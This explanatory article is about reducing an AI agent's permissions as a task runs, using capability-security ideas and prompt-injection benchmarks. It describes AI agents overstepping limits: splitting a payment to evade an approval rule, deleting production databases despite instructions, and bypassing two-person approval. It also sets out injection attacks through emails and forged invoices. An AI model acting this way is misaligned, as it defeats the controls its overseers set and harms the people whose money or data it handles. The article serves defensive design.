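# Shrinking an AI agent's authority as its task runs longer

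## What an agent's authority is and how it can be misused

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps by calling tools, which are software functions that read a mailbox, search the web, write a file or make a payment. Each call needs a permission, which is a rule that allows it. An agent usually receives all its permissions when the task starts and keeps them until the task ends, even if it has read a lot of text written by strangers. Some newer designs take permissions away while the agent is working. They borrow heavily from computer security research that began in the 1960s, including most of their vocabulary.

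### The agent loop and the monitor

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes the standard agent loop. The software around the model keeps a context, which is the text the model has read so far. The context starts with the developer's instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. At each step the software feeds the whole context to the model, which produces either a final answer or a tool call. If it produces a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the result to the context and starts the next step. An email that the agent reads at step 5 is therefore still in the context at step 16 and can affect what the model does then.

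*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates retrieval tools, which collect information, from execution tools, which change something in the outside world. Roughly speaking, an agent takes in strangers' text through retrieval tools and does damage through execution tools, though a search query can also leak a secret.

A monitor is trusted software outside the model that allows or denies each tool call. For example, when the model proposes a payment, the monitor compares the proposal with the permissions in force at that moment, and the payment tool runs only if the proposal passes. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), called this principle complete mediation, meaning that the system must check every access to every object. They were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an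 earlier check, because someone then has to update that result whenever authority changes. This is a minor worry if permissions stay fixed for a whole run, but if they shrink during the run, an outdated approval can let through a call the agent is no longer allowed to make.

*Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) proves that the model cannot do this checking itself with certainty. The proof compares two runs in which the user makes the same request and the model reads exactly the same text. In one run, a document in that text comes from a colleague who has the right to order the action; in the other, it comes from an attacker who does not. A deterministic rule that uses only the request and the text must give the same answer both times, so it either admits an unauthorised action or refuses a legitimate one. The information that separates the two runs, who wrote the document, is in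 records outside the model. The proof assumes the worst about the model's behaviour. Training may still make models harder to fool, but it cannot guarantee a correct check.

### A task in twenty steps

Suppose an office worker asks an agent to pay this week's catering invoice and confirm to the sender. The agent takes twenty steps.

| Steps | What the agent does | Who wrote the text that comes back |
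| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–3 | Reads the company's list of approved vendors | Company staff |
| 4–15 | Reads twelve emails, one of which holds the invoice | Anyone who has the address |
| 16 | Pays the invoice | The bank's software |
| 17 | Replies to the sender | The mail software |
| 18–20 | Files the records | The file system |

The emails are untrusted content, meaning text that someone other than the user or the operator (the organisation that runs the agent) may have written. The vendor list is trusted as long as only company staff can edit it. To complete the task, the agent needs permission to read files, read mail, make payments, send mail and write files. It uses the payment permission once, at step 16, but under the usual arrangement holds it for all twenty steps.

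### Permission and authority

Security research distinguishes permission from authority, though the words are close to synonyms in everyday English. An agent's permissions cover what it may do directly, while its authority is everything it can bring about with those permissions, directly or through others. The difference determines how much good it does to take a permission away.

Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), illustrate this with two programs, Alice and Bob. Alice has permission to read a certain file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file despite lacking permission. Alan Karp gave a more familiar case in *Permity* (2026), a mailing-list thread that David Nicol began. Only the administrator and the web server have permission to read the file behind a home page. But any visitor who requests the page will see what is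 in the file, because the server reads it and sends it to them, so someone who looked only at permissions might wrongly conclude that the file was a safe place for secrets. Karp added that a program's authority can change while its permissions stay the same, if a program it calls starts to behave differently.

The office agent can be in the same position. Say the accounts department runs a second agent that pays any bill a colleague forwards to it. The first agent can then cause payments by sending mail, so it keeps its authority to make payments even after a monitor withdraws its payment permission. The company's losses depend on that authority, but the monitor can only change permissions. According to Miller and Shapiro, the arrangement of permissions alone gives only a cautious bound on what a program might eventually do. It can reliably rule some actions out, but it can't show which of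 the remaining actions are actually possible. Narrowing those down requires knowing how the other programs behave. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of permission, authority and these bounds.

Ambient authority is authority that applies to every action an agent takes because of who the agent is, without anyone naming it for that action. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines it as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper compares it to a world without keys, where doors open by themselves for anyone who is worthy. Unix file permissions work this way. A program asks to open a file without presenting a credential, and the system allows or refuses the request based on whose account the program runs under. An ordinary agent's payment permission is also ambient.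 It covers the caterer's invoice and any other transfer, because the system checks only whether the agent may pay.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Saltzer and Schroeder's best-known principle is least privilege, which means that every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. Their main reason was that a program with few privileges can do little harm when something goes wrong. If someone misuses a privilege, there are also fewer programs to investigate.

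Ordinary software has mostly not followed the principle. Miller and Shapiro give the example of the card game Solitaire, which needs only to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a game. On the common operating systems of 2003, it ran with all of its user's authority and could have searched the user's email without breaking any rules. They also pointed out that the principle is ambiguous, since "privilege" might mean permission or authority. For agents, the length of "the job" is ambiguous too. The office agent may hold its payment permission for twenty steps if the job is the whole task, but for only one step if each step counts as a job.

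*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes what went wrong when a program had too much authority. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had a compiler that recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so staff gave the compiler a licence to write any file there. The directory also contained the company's billing file. The compiler let users name a file to receive debugging output, and one user entered the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system let it write to that file, which destroyed the billing information.

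No line of the compiler's code was faulty. Hardy concluded that the compiler had two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own licence, but no way to specify which one to use for each file. Tymshare tried a system call that let a program switch between two sources of authority, or "hats", but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both name a file and grant permission to use it.

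An agent that reads mail is this kind of deputy, and it is easier to confuse. The compiler's code fixed what it would do, so the careless or malicious user could only choose a file name. The text an agent reads can determine both which tool it calls next and what it passes to that tool.

### Prompt injection, hijacked agents and misaligned agents

In prompt injection, a model follows instructions hidden in untrusted content as if the user had given them. Some writers also count instructions that a user types in directly, and call the hidden kind "indirect" prompt injection. Kim, Choi and Lee trace the problem to the lack of a boundary between instructions and data. Conventional computers can mark a region of memory as data so that the processor won't run anything stored there. A language model has no equivalent mark, and everything in its context can influence its next output.

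Suppose that in the catering task, the seventh email, which the agent reads at step 10, comes from an attacker. Below some ordinary text, it contains an instruction to transfer 4,000 euros to a given account before doing anything else. If the model complies, it has become a hijacked agent, meaning one that is following an attacker's instructions. A monitor that checks only whether this agent may make payments will let the transfer through. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a set of testing code, uses "agent hijacking" in much the same sense. The survey by Kim, Liu and colleagues lists incidents outside the laboratory in which attackers used prompt injection to reach private GitHub repositories, and others in which they got into people's bank accounts through web-browsing agents.

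An attacker can also do harm without giving any instruction. Kim and colleagues describe data injection, in which the attacker supplies false information and relies on the agent's effort to be helpful. In their example, a user asks an agent to look up how to install a program and then install it, and the agent finds a fake guide and runs the attacker's commands. In the catering task, the attacker could forge an invoice with the wrong account number. An agent that pays it is still carrying out the user's request, but using false information. The best defence is probably the vendor list from steps 1 to 3.

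A misaligned agent pursues something its user or operator does not want, with no attacker involved. Suppose the company requires a manager's approval for payments above 500 euros and the catering bill comes to 800. An agent trying to finish the task might send two payments of 400. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, covers this sort of harm, in which an agent fulfils a harmless request in a way the user did not intend. However, the brief's term "misaligned agent actions" also includes the results of prompt injection. The narrower sense is more helpful for deciding when to withdraw a permission, because an outsider's email cannot hijack the office agent until it opens its first email at step 4, whereas a misaligned agent may go wrong at step 1.

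### Measuring misuse

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test environment of the same name that many later studies use. It gives agents 97 user tasks in simulations of an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a named file, much like a smaller version of the catering task. The benchmark *AutoDojo* (2026) classes that request as "param-open", meaning that the user has chosen the action but details such as the amount have to come from the file.

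For the attacks, Debenedetti and colleagues wrote separate attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account, and paired every goal with every user task in the same environment. The first version had 40 tasks and 6 goals in the workspace, 21 and 5 in Slack, 20 and 7 in travel, and 16 and 9 in banking:

40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 attacked cases.

*SecOPD* (2026) reports that the total had reached 949 cases by version 1.2.1. All of the increase is in the workspace, which grew from 240 cases to 560, the number that 14 goals would give.

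These runs measure utility and attack success rate. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes, measured with or without an attack under way. Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Ordinary code checks whether each task or attack succeeded by inspecting the simulated world afterwards, for instance to see whether money has moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo also runs each attacker goal as a plain user request, which shows whether the agent could have achieved it at all.

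The two numbers need to be read together, since an agent that refuses every action has an attack success rate of zero. *CT0* (2026), a study of a cybersecurity model, reports both for 32 AgentDojo tasks with two fixed attacks. Without a guard, the agent completed 23 of the 32 tasks when no attack was present, and the attacks succeeded in 16 of 64 attempts. One guard model cut successful attacks to 4 but also cut completed tasks to 13. Another did much better on both, with 2 successful attacks and 22 completed tasks. A fixed pattern-matching filter stopped every attack, but with it the agent completed its task in only 18 of the 64 runs under attack, compared with 42 without a guard.

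A low attack success rate may also just mean that the attack is old. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) used ten tasks from AgentDojo version 1.2.2 and found that the benchmark's own attack text failed against every model tested, while other planted texts succeeded on the same tasks. AgentDojo's tasks also leave little time for permissions to shrink, since the average run takes three steps according to *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with longer tasks.

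### Three triggers for taking permissions away

Withdrawing access while someone is using it is a long-standing problem. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that letting the person finish may be unacceptable if the data turns out to be sensitive, but cutting off access immediately may severely disrupt the work. In June 2026, the Frontier Model Forum still listed permissions that follow the needs of each step of a task as an open research question.

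The designs differ mainly in what triggers the withdrawal. Some end the payment permission after a set number of minutes or tool calls, regardless of what the agent has read. Others use a fence, a rule that ends the permission when the agent is exposed to untrusted content. In the catering task, a fence would end it no later than when the agent opens the first email, twelve steps before the payment. A third kind adds each action's risk to a running total and ends the permission when the total reaches a limit.

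## The argument for reducing authority during a task

The case for taking permissions away from a working agent rests on four premises:

1. The chance that an attacker has hijacked the agent, or that the agent has drifted from its task, rises over the run.
2. A hijacked or drifting agent tends to stay that way.
3. The authority that the rest of the task needs falls, or the agent can regain it cheaply.
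4. Software outside the model enforces the limit.

If risk builds up during a task and a hijacked agent stays hijacked, the agent deserves less trust at step 200 than at step 1. That alone doesn't justify taking away its permissions, because it may need all of them for its last steps. Any limit also has to be one that a hijacked model can't ignore.

### How the risk adds up

Suppose that each piece of untrusted content has a 0.5% chance of hijacking the agent, that the readings are independent, and that a hijack lasts until the run ends. The agent gets through n readings unharmed with probability 0.995ⁿ, so

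chance of a hijack by reading n = 1 − 0.995ⁿ.

This comes to about 6% for the twelve emails in the catering task and about 63% for a job with 200 readings. Each reading carries the same risk, but the total rises because a hijack at any earlier reading is still in effect.

If a hijack wore off after one step, the chance of finding the agent hijacked would be 0.5% at every step, and there would be no reason to trust it less late in the run. If the agent instead had a 10% chance of recovering at each further reading, the chance that it is hijacked would level off at 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.1), or about 4.8%, and would almost reach that level by the 50th reading. A rule that kept removing permissions after that point would do so even though the risk had stopped growing.

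The 0.5% is an illustration. The actual rate is the chance that a text contains an injection multiplied by the chance that the model follows it. In *When Consent Outlives Context*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured something close to the second number on 508 AgentDojo attack cases. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted the harmful action in about 90% of cases, GPT-4.1 in 37% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 0.2%. For GPT-4.1, a rate of 0.5% per reading would therefore correspond to an injection in roughly one email out of 74. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rate would be 0.2% even if every email contained an attack, though 200 such emails would still give a 33% chance of at least one harmful attempt.

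These figures could be too low or too high. The attacks all used one fixed template, and an attacker who tailored the text to the model would probably succeed more often. But readings aren't independent. A model that resists an attack once will probably resist the next copy of it, which makes the true total lower than the formula gives for the same average rate.

### Behaviour in longer runs

The arithmetic works with a constant risk per step. Several research groups have looked for a rising one, with mixed results.

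*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports one of the clearest declines in rule-following. The study ran 12 models through a scripted debugging session a total of 4,416 times. At turn 2, the model read a policy file with three requirements and five prohibitions. At a turn between the 5th and the 25th, it had to write an incident report, which code checked against the rules. In the main condition, the model also received 20 extra tool descriptions, which added about 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Mistral Large 3 followed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it included the required incident number every time. Gemma 4 31B had almost no violations at any length.

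All eight rules concerned formatting, so it is unclear whether compliance with a ban on sending out customer data would fade at the same rate. Failures also rose with the amount of text in the context and had almost no separate relation to the number of turns. If that holds more widely, a limit based on steps would suit this kind of failure poorly, and one based on tokens would work better. Repeating the rules early enough restored compliance, and this restricts the agent less than removing a permission.

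OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) similarly reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training on this skill produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. But *When Refusals Fail* (2025) found that, with 200,000 tokens of context, GPT-4.1-nano's refusals of harmful requests rose from about 5% to about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10%.

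Findings on goal drift have changed quickly as models have improved. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) had agents in a simulated stock-trading job pursue a temporary goal and then return to their original one. They drifted more after longer temporary phases. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) ran newer models through 30 steps of the same simulation. The agent had to maximise profit while receiving messages that urged it to care about emissions instead. Every model except the older GPT-4o-mini showed essentially no drift.

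The relationship between run length and attack success also differs between studies. In *AgentLAB* (2026), attacks that spread a malicious goal over several turns succeeded more often when the attacker had more turns. One of these attacks reached a success rate of about 90% against Qwen-3 by the third turn. This is good evidence that exposure accumulates, but not that the agent weakens with time, because more turns give the attacker more attempts. In *AgentDyn*, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded most often in runs of about six steps and less often in longer ones. Utility in the same tests fell from 100% in two-step runs to 23.6% in runs of more than ten steps, so attacks may often have failed in longer runs because the agent was no longer able to finish tasks, whether the user's or the attacker's.

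Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, varied which tool result contained the injection. In 20 scenarios, GPT-4o-mini obeyed an injection in the first tool result 12 times, in the second 4 times, in the third twice, and in the fourth or fifth never. The count fell mostly because the agent had finished before it reached the later injections. Among runs that reached the injection, it obeyed in 12 of 18 at the first position, 4 of 7 at the second and 2 of 7 at the third, too few runs to show a trend in resistance. Claude Haiku 4.5 never obeyed an injection.

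Whether a misaligned agent breaks rules may depend more on whether it gets stuck than on how long it has run. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave four models tasks that they could not complete without breaking a documented rule. In one, the agent had to shrink a data store below a size limit, but the only records left to delete were under a legal hold. When the researchers told the agent not to stop until it had finished, and reminded it up to six times if it tried to stop, the share of runs with rule violations rose from 29.2% to 58.3%. The experiment didn't vary run length separately, but an agent on a long job has more chances to hit an obstacle like this while its software is prompting it to continue.

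The argument from accumulation is therefore stronger for hijacking than for misalignment. Each time an agent reads untrusted content, an attacker gets a new opportunity to hijack it, and a monitor can count these readings. Drift depends heavily on the model and may not occur at all within 30 steps.

### Whether a hijack lasts

Because an injected email stays in the context, a hijack could last for the rest of the run. Menon and colleagues tested the effect of a bad history by letting GPT-4o-mini drift for 30 steps and then having a different model continue from the same context for ten more. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not drifted on their own, continued the drift. The reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently, and in a harder version with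 a 32-step temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 did.

The 2025 goal-drift report found that a good history helps in the same way. GPT-4o mini kept to its goal better when it continued a run that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had started than when it continued its own. Some of the persistence comes from the text of the run, so switching to a better model halfway through may not fix it. But none of these runs contained an injection, so they are only indirect evidence about hijacking. Menon and colleagues also repeated the test in a simulated emergency room and found that the effect depended heavily on the setting.

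Some hijacks can persist after the task ends. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveys agents that keep memories, credentials and other records between tasks. A memory poisoned in one session can take effect much later, when the attacker's text is no longer in the context. If an agent's exposure count resets to zero at the start of each task, it won't include that earlier exposure.

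A hijack can do damage quickly, though. In the catering example, the agent reads the attacker's email at step 10 and could make the payment at step 11. Misaligned agents can act just as fast. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes an incident in which a Cursor coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds, using an access token issued for managing internet domains. A permission that expired after ten minutes would have made no difference. To stop a fast attack, the monitor has to remove the permission before the agent reads the dangerous text. Removing it later helps only against attacks that take several steps or depend on a later opportunity.

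### What the rest of the task needs

The main objection to shrinking authority is that in many tasks the agent reads first and acts last. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, give several examples of tasks that move into a more consequential phase: from testing code to committing it, from drafting a message to sending it, and from browsing to buying. The agent and its tools may stay the same, but the agent needs more authority in the later phase. By then it has also done most of its reading, so it needs the most authority when its exposure is greatest.

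The catering task has this shape. The table counts the steps for which the agent holds each permission without using it.

| Permission | Steps that use it | Idle steps before first use | Idle steps after last use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read files | 3 | 0 | 17 |
| Read mail | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Make payments | 1 | 15 | 4 |
| Send mail | 1 | 16 | 3 |
| Write files | 3 | 17 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 51 | 29 |

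Five permissions held for twenty steps make 100 permission-steps, of which the agent uses 20. A monitor that ended each permission after its last use would remove 29 of the 80 idle ones. The other 51 come before a permission's first use, including the twelve steps when the agent reads strangers' emails while holding a payment permission. Ending that permission at step 17 does little good, because by then the dangerous period is over.

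So the claim that an agent needs less authority as the run goes on is false for the permission that matters most in this task. It may still be true that the agent can regain authority with little loss. The monitor could withdraw the payment permission before the first email and restore it at step 16 for one payment to an approved vendor. Some tasks would go unfinished, and if a person has to approve each restoration, that person may stop reading the requests.

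Other tasks suit a shrinking set of permissions much better. Suppose an agent fetches sales figures from a confidential database and then searches the web for comparable companies. It needs the database only at the start, so the monitor can withdraw access before the first search without disrupting the task. However, the figures remain in the agent's context, so a hijacked agent could still leak them through a search query.

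### What happens when nobody takes permissions back

Without a deliberate rule, an agent's authority often grows. Zhang and colleagues examined how eight coding agents store a user's approvals and found that four save them as reusable rules. Goose saves only the name of the tool, Google's Gemini CLI saves only the first word of the command, OpenAI's Codex saves the opening part of the command, and OpenCode saves the exact command. A Gemini CLI user who approves a change to the access settings of one file therefore also approves later uses of that command on other files.

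To measure the effect, the researchers collected the approvals that harmless tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, would generate. They then took actions from other tasks that would normally require the user's permission and measured the share that the saved approvals let through without asking. For Gemini CLI, the share was 0.12 after one task, 0.44 after two and 0.84 after 64. For Goose, it was 1.00 after one task. Codex and OpenCode reached only 0.12 and 0.11 after 64 tasks. These approvals built up without an attacker, and each one was reasonable when the user gave it.

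The researchers next tested what an attacker could do with the leftovers. In the 508 AgentDojo cases, they fixed a history of harmless tasks in advance, without checking whether its approvals would help the attack. They split the attack success rate into three factors:

P(success) = P(attempt) × P(no approval needed, given an attempt) × P(success, given that the action ran).

For GPT-4.1 after 64 tasks, the success rate was 0.408 × 0.995 × 0.687, or about 0.279. With no history, the middle factor and therefore the success rate were zero, because every harmful action required a new approval and the test setup never gave one. GPT-4.1's rate of attempting the harmful action rose only from 0.368 to 0.408, so almost all of the increase in its success rate came from the permissions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest success rate, 35.1%, and Claude Sonnet 5 stayed at zero because it attempted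 only one harmful action at each history length.

Limiting each approval to the exact recipient or file cut GPT-4.1's attack success rate from 27.9% to 2.9%, and ending approvals with the task cut it to zero. However, if approvals end with the task, the user has to approve the same harmless action again in the next one. Exact matching can also miss changes in what an approved command does. In a test on the live Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose products, the researchers left approved commands unchanged but altered what they did, for example by substituting a different program under the same name. Old approvals raised attack success by an average of 24.9 percentage points across 55 cases.

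These experiments concern authority that persists from one task to the next, and they don't measure risk within a single run. But the same mechanism leaves the office agent with a payment permission at step 20. In both cases, someone granted authority for a reason, and it continued after that reason no longer applied.

The same thing happens outside the laboratory. Wang and colleagues coded 695 incidents from two public databases and found 44 in which authority that a user had delegated for one purpose extended into other activities. In 28 of these, the agent was working with little human involvement. In one incident, in December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access when it was assigned to fix a bug. That access let it bypass a rule requiring two people to approve production changes, and it took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.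 They also found 56 incidents in which behaviour drifted over repeated use. The categories overlap and the databases contain only reported incidents, so 44 out of 695 is not an estimate of how common the problem is.

Researchers have paid less attention to taking authority back than to how it accumulates. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works on agents that keep state over time and found that the works focus more on storing and retrieving state than on governing it or giving it up. One risk they describe is a saved credential that still works long after the user meant it to expire.

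### Enforcing the limit outside the model

A limit written only in the prompt is open to all the failures above. The model may lose track of it or follow an attacker's text instead. Wang and colleagues argue that an agent treats a written prohibition as one request among others. One of their examples is Replit's coding agent, which deleted a customer's production database in July 2025 despite an explicit instruction to change nothing.

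Software can also delete the rule by accident. When a session grows too long, many agents summarise the older text to make room, a process called compaction. *Governance Decay* (2026) describes how this can remove safety rules. Its test gives the agent a rule, fills the context with harmless work until compaction occurs, and then makes a request that the agent can fulfil only by breaking the rule. A comparison run keeps the full rule in the context. A monitor avoids this problem by storing permissions outside the context, where a summary can't change them.

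There is some evidence that outside enforcement holds up over several steps. *ROPE* (2026) presents a defence that applies rules according to where content came from, and tests it on AgentLAB's attack cases. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 28.7% to 71.0% of cases across three models. With ROPE, none succeeded. MELON, an existing defence, also kept the attack success rate at or below 0.4%, but agents using it completed only 13.9% to 26.8% of tasks under attack. The attack cases predate ROPE, so they weren't designed to get around it, and a success rate of zero against attackers who adapt to the defence would be much stronger evidence.

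*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and reaches a similar position. They argue that a system should decide on authority at each tool call, when it knows the requested action, instead of granting broad trust at the start. They also warn that this approach can allow a series of calls that are each acceptable but unacceptable in total. An agent that split the catering bill to stay under the approval limit would exploit this weakness. The review lists limits on such totals among the main unsolved problems.

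### Earned authority and the fixed ceiling

The opposing view is that authority should grow with experience. A company lets a new bookkeeper sign for larger sums after a year of accurate accounts, and lowering the limit instead would seem perverse. Similarly, an agent that has handled a thousand invoices correctly has given some evidence of competence. A monitor that doesn't take this record into account will interrupt good agents as often as bad ones, and the company may switch it off because of the wasted effort.

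According to Anthropic figures that Lee and colleagues cite, new users let the company's coding agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often during complex tasks. This suggests that experienced users still supervise the agent but have moved from approving every step to watching for trouble, which may be a better use of their attention.

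A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Suppose an agent has read 200 untrusted texts without being hijacked. If its true risk were 1.5% per text, it would still have about a 5% chance of producing that record, so the record can't comfortably rule out that rate. At that rate, the agent would have a 17% chance of being hijacked while reading the next twelve emails. If none of the 200 texts contained an attack, the record doesn't show whether the agent can resist one. The agent could also have been hijacked already and be waiting for a larger payment before it acts.

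Trust also changes how people supervise. Lee and colleagues compared scripted users on three of their four models, all under the same pressure to finish. When the user said they trusted the agent and told it to keep going, it broke the rules in 65.3% of runs, about as often as when it worked alone. When the user asked why it had taken each action, the rate was 41.7%. Wang and colleagues describe a fatal case of relaxed supervision outside office work. After months of regular use, a Tesla driver had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was engaged on his last trip.

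Zhang and Zhang propose a compromise that allows an agent to earn authority but fixes the maximum in advance. When the user grants authority, they set a ceiling, B. At time t, the software may propose a set of permitted effects, and the monitor allows only the part inside the ceiling:

active authority at time t = proposed authority at time t ∩ B.

Active authority can shrink at any time without justification. It can grow only when the evidence meets a condition that the user set at the start. Only a new grant from the user can raise B, whatever the evidence from the run. The grant also lists the kinds of change under which it may remain in force, such as a new tool or a move from drafting to sending. If any other kind of change occurs, the monitor suspends the grant, even if the requested action is small.

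For the office agent, B might be one payment of up to 1,000 euros to a vendor on the approved list. The agent could start with a limit of 500 euros and move up to 1,000 after the accounts department has confirmed ten earlier payments. If the agent then tries to send 4,000 euros to a stranger because of an email, the monitor blocks the payment, however good the agent's record is. The most a hijacked agent could do with this grant is pay 1,000 euros to an approved vendor. Without the limit of one payment, it could do so repeatedly.

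Zhang and Zhang prove that every protected effect stays within a ceiling the user set, provided the monitor checks every action, correctly bounds what each action can do, and is beyond the agent's control. Any authority the agent passes on must also stay within a ceiling. The proof doesn't count evidence that the agent can produce itself, such as tests it ran and reported as passed. If the agent could reach the 1,000-euro limit with faked evidence, the proof guarantees only that limit, not the 500-euro one. Guaranteeing a lower limit requires evidence the agent can't produce, such as a person's signature or an independent evaluation.

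This arrangement is compatible with shrinking authority during a task, because an agent builds its record over many tasks but its exposure to untrusted content builds up within a single task. An agent with a good history could start the day with the higher payment limit and still lose it when it opens the first email. Choosing the ceiling is the difficult part. Zhang and Zhang offer a formal model without measurements, and they acknowledge that a high ceiling weakens the protection while a low one interrupts useful work.

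## Permissions that can be narrowed but not widened

A limit on an agent's authority is ineffective if the agent can raise it. Operating-system researchers faced the same problem long before language models, and many turned to capabilities. Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) suggests that the literature on capabilities probably begins with a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn. Some recent agent systems use capabilities directly, while others borrow only the principle that a program may reduce its permissions but needs someone else's approval to expand them.

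### Capabilities and access lists

The capabilities Hardy preferred were references to files, but a capability can also be a token and can cover any kind of resource. In *Robust Composition*, Miller (2006) describes a reference as an indivisible combination of the designation of an object, permission to use it and the means of reaching it. Miller and Shapiro say that Dennis and Van Horn's 1966 design already had all the access-control features of this model.

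Most operating systems use access lists instead. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) presents a table with a row for each resource, such as a folder, and a column for each agent. Each row is an access list showing who may use that resource, while each column contains one agent's capabilities, which are everything it may use.

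How a program refers to the thing it wants to use matters more than how its permissions are stored. The table makes the difference look like one of storage alone, a conclusion Miller considers a common misreading of Butler Lampson's early work on such tables.

Miller and Shapiro illustrate this with two Unix commands that copy a file. The command "cp foo.txt bar.txt" gives the program cp two names. The program has to open the files itself, so it needs permission to open any file the user might name. In "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", the user's command shell opens both files and hands them to the program cat, already open. Those two open files are all the authority cat needs for the job. (Unix gives it the user's full authority anyway.)

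A payment tool that accepts any account number as text is like the cp command, which accepts any file name. The model can enter any account, so the monitor has to judge whether it is the right one. If the tool accepts only a reference to an entry in the vendor list, the model can't request a payment to anyone who isn't on the list.

### Making a weaker capability

Attenuation means making a weaker capability from a stronger one, never the reverse. The usual method is a wrapper. Suppose a program has a capability to read and write the company's files. It creates a small object that keeps this capability private and passes on only read requests, then gives that object to the agent. The agent can read files but can't write them, and it can't extract the original capability from the wrapper. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post from a security software company, gives the example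 of a wrapper that allows reading in a single subdirectory.

The wrapper is a capability too, so the agent can wrap it again and pass something weaker to a second agent. Wrappers can also give two programs different access to one resource. Miller and Shapiro put two wrappers around a single stored number, one that can only set it and one that can only read it. The program with the first wrapper can send numbers to the program with the second, which can't send anything back. Critics had argued for years that capability systems could not enforce a one-way rule like this.

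### Revocation through a forwarding object

A plain capability has no off switch. If Alice gives Bob a capability to use a service called Carol, Bob has full and permanent access. In 1974 Redell published a solution that works as follows:

1. Alice creates two objects, a forwarder and a revoker, which share one variable. The variable holds her capability to Carol.
2. She gives Bob the forwarder and keeps the revoker.
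3. The forwarder passes each of Bob's requests to whatever the variable holds.
4. When Alice uses the revoker, it empties the variable, and Bob's later requests go nowhere.

Bob still has the only capability Alice ever gave him, so his permissions are unchanged, but he has lost his authority over Carol. Miller and Shapiro use this example to explain why some researchers thought revocation was infeasible in capability systems. Those researchers looked only at permissions, and Bob never had permission to use Carol directly. A security officer can make the same mistake, since a list of everyone with permission to use Carol would omit Bob even while the forwarder was working.

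The method fails if Carol gives Bob a direct reference to herself, for instance in a reply, because he can then bypass the forwarder. Alice also can't take back information that Bob has already copied.

A monitor in front of a payment tool is a forwarder of this kind. Every call goes through it, so revocation takes effect at the agent's next call. Signed tokens that a service can check by itself are harder to cancel. Subramanian and Sengupta consider revocation "extremely hard or even impossible" if the service never contacts anyone, and they accept the delay of an online check in most cases. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, a standards group, lists seven things people need when they share authority, including revocation, attenuation and the ability to pass on a delegated permission. It makes an exception for network failures that cut one side off from the other.

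### Giving up a capability for good

Miller lists the four ways Bob can get a reference to Carol. He can have it from the start, create Carol himself, receive it from whoever creates him, or receive it from someone who can already reach both of them. Bob can delete a reference from his own memory, but he can't make a new one from the references he has left. After he deletes his only reference to Carol, he can regain it only if someone else gives it back. Deletion is therefore a weak guarantee that he has lost access if he first left a copy with a program that would return it, and a strong one if nobody he can reach has a copy.

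Some operating systems let ordinary programs restrict themselves in a similar way. On OpenBSD, a program can call the function pledge with a list of the kinds of operations it still needs. The system normally kills the program if it attempts anything else. Later calls to pledge can shorten the list but not extend it. FreeBSD's Capsicum has a mode in which a program can use files it has already opened but can't open new ones by name. The program can't leave this mode after entering it.

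Programs that use these features typically open what they need, then drop their privileges before processing untrusted data. An agent that reads sales figures from a confidential database and then searches the web could likewise give up its database access before the search. The office agent couldn't give up its permission to make payments before reading the emails, because it has to make a payment afterwards.

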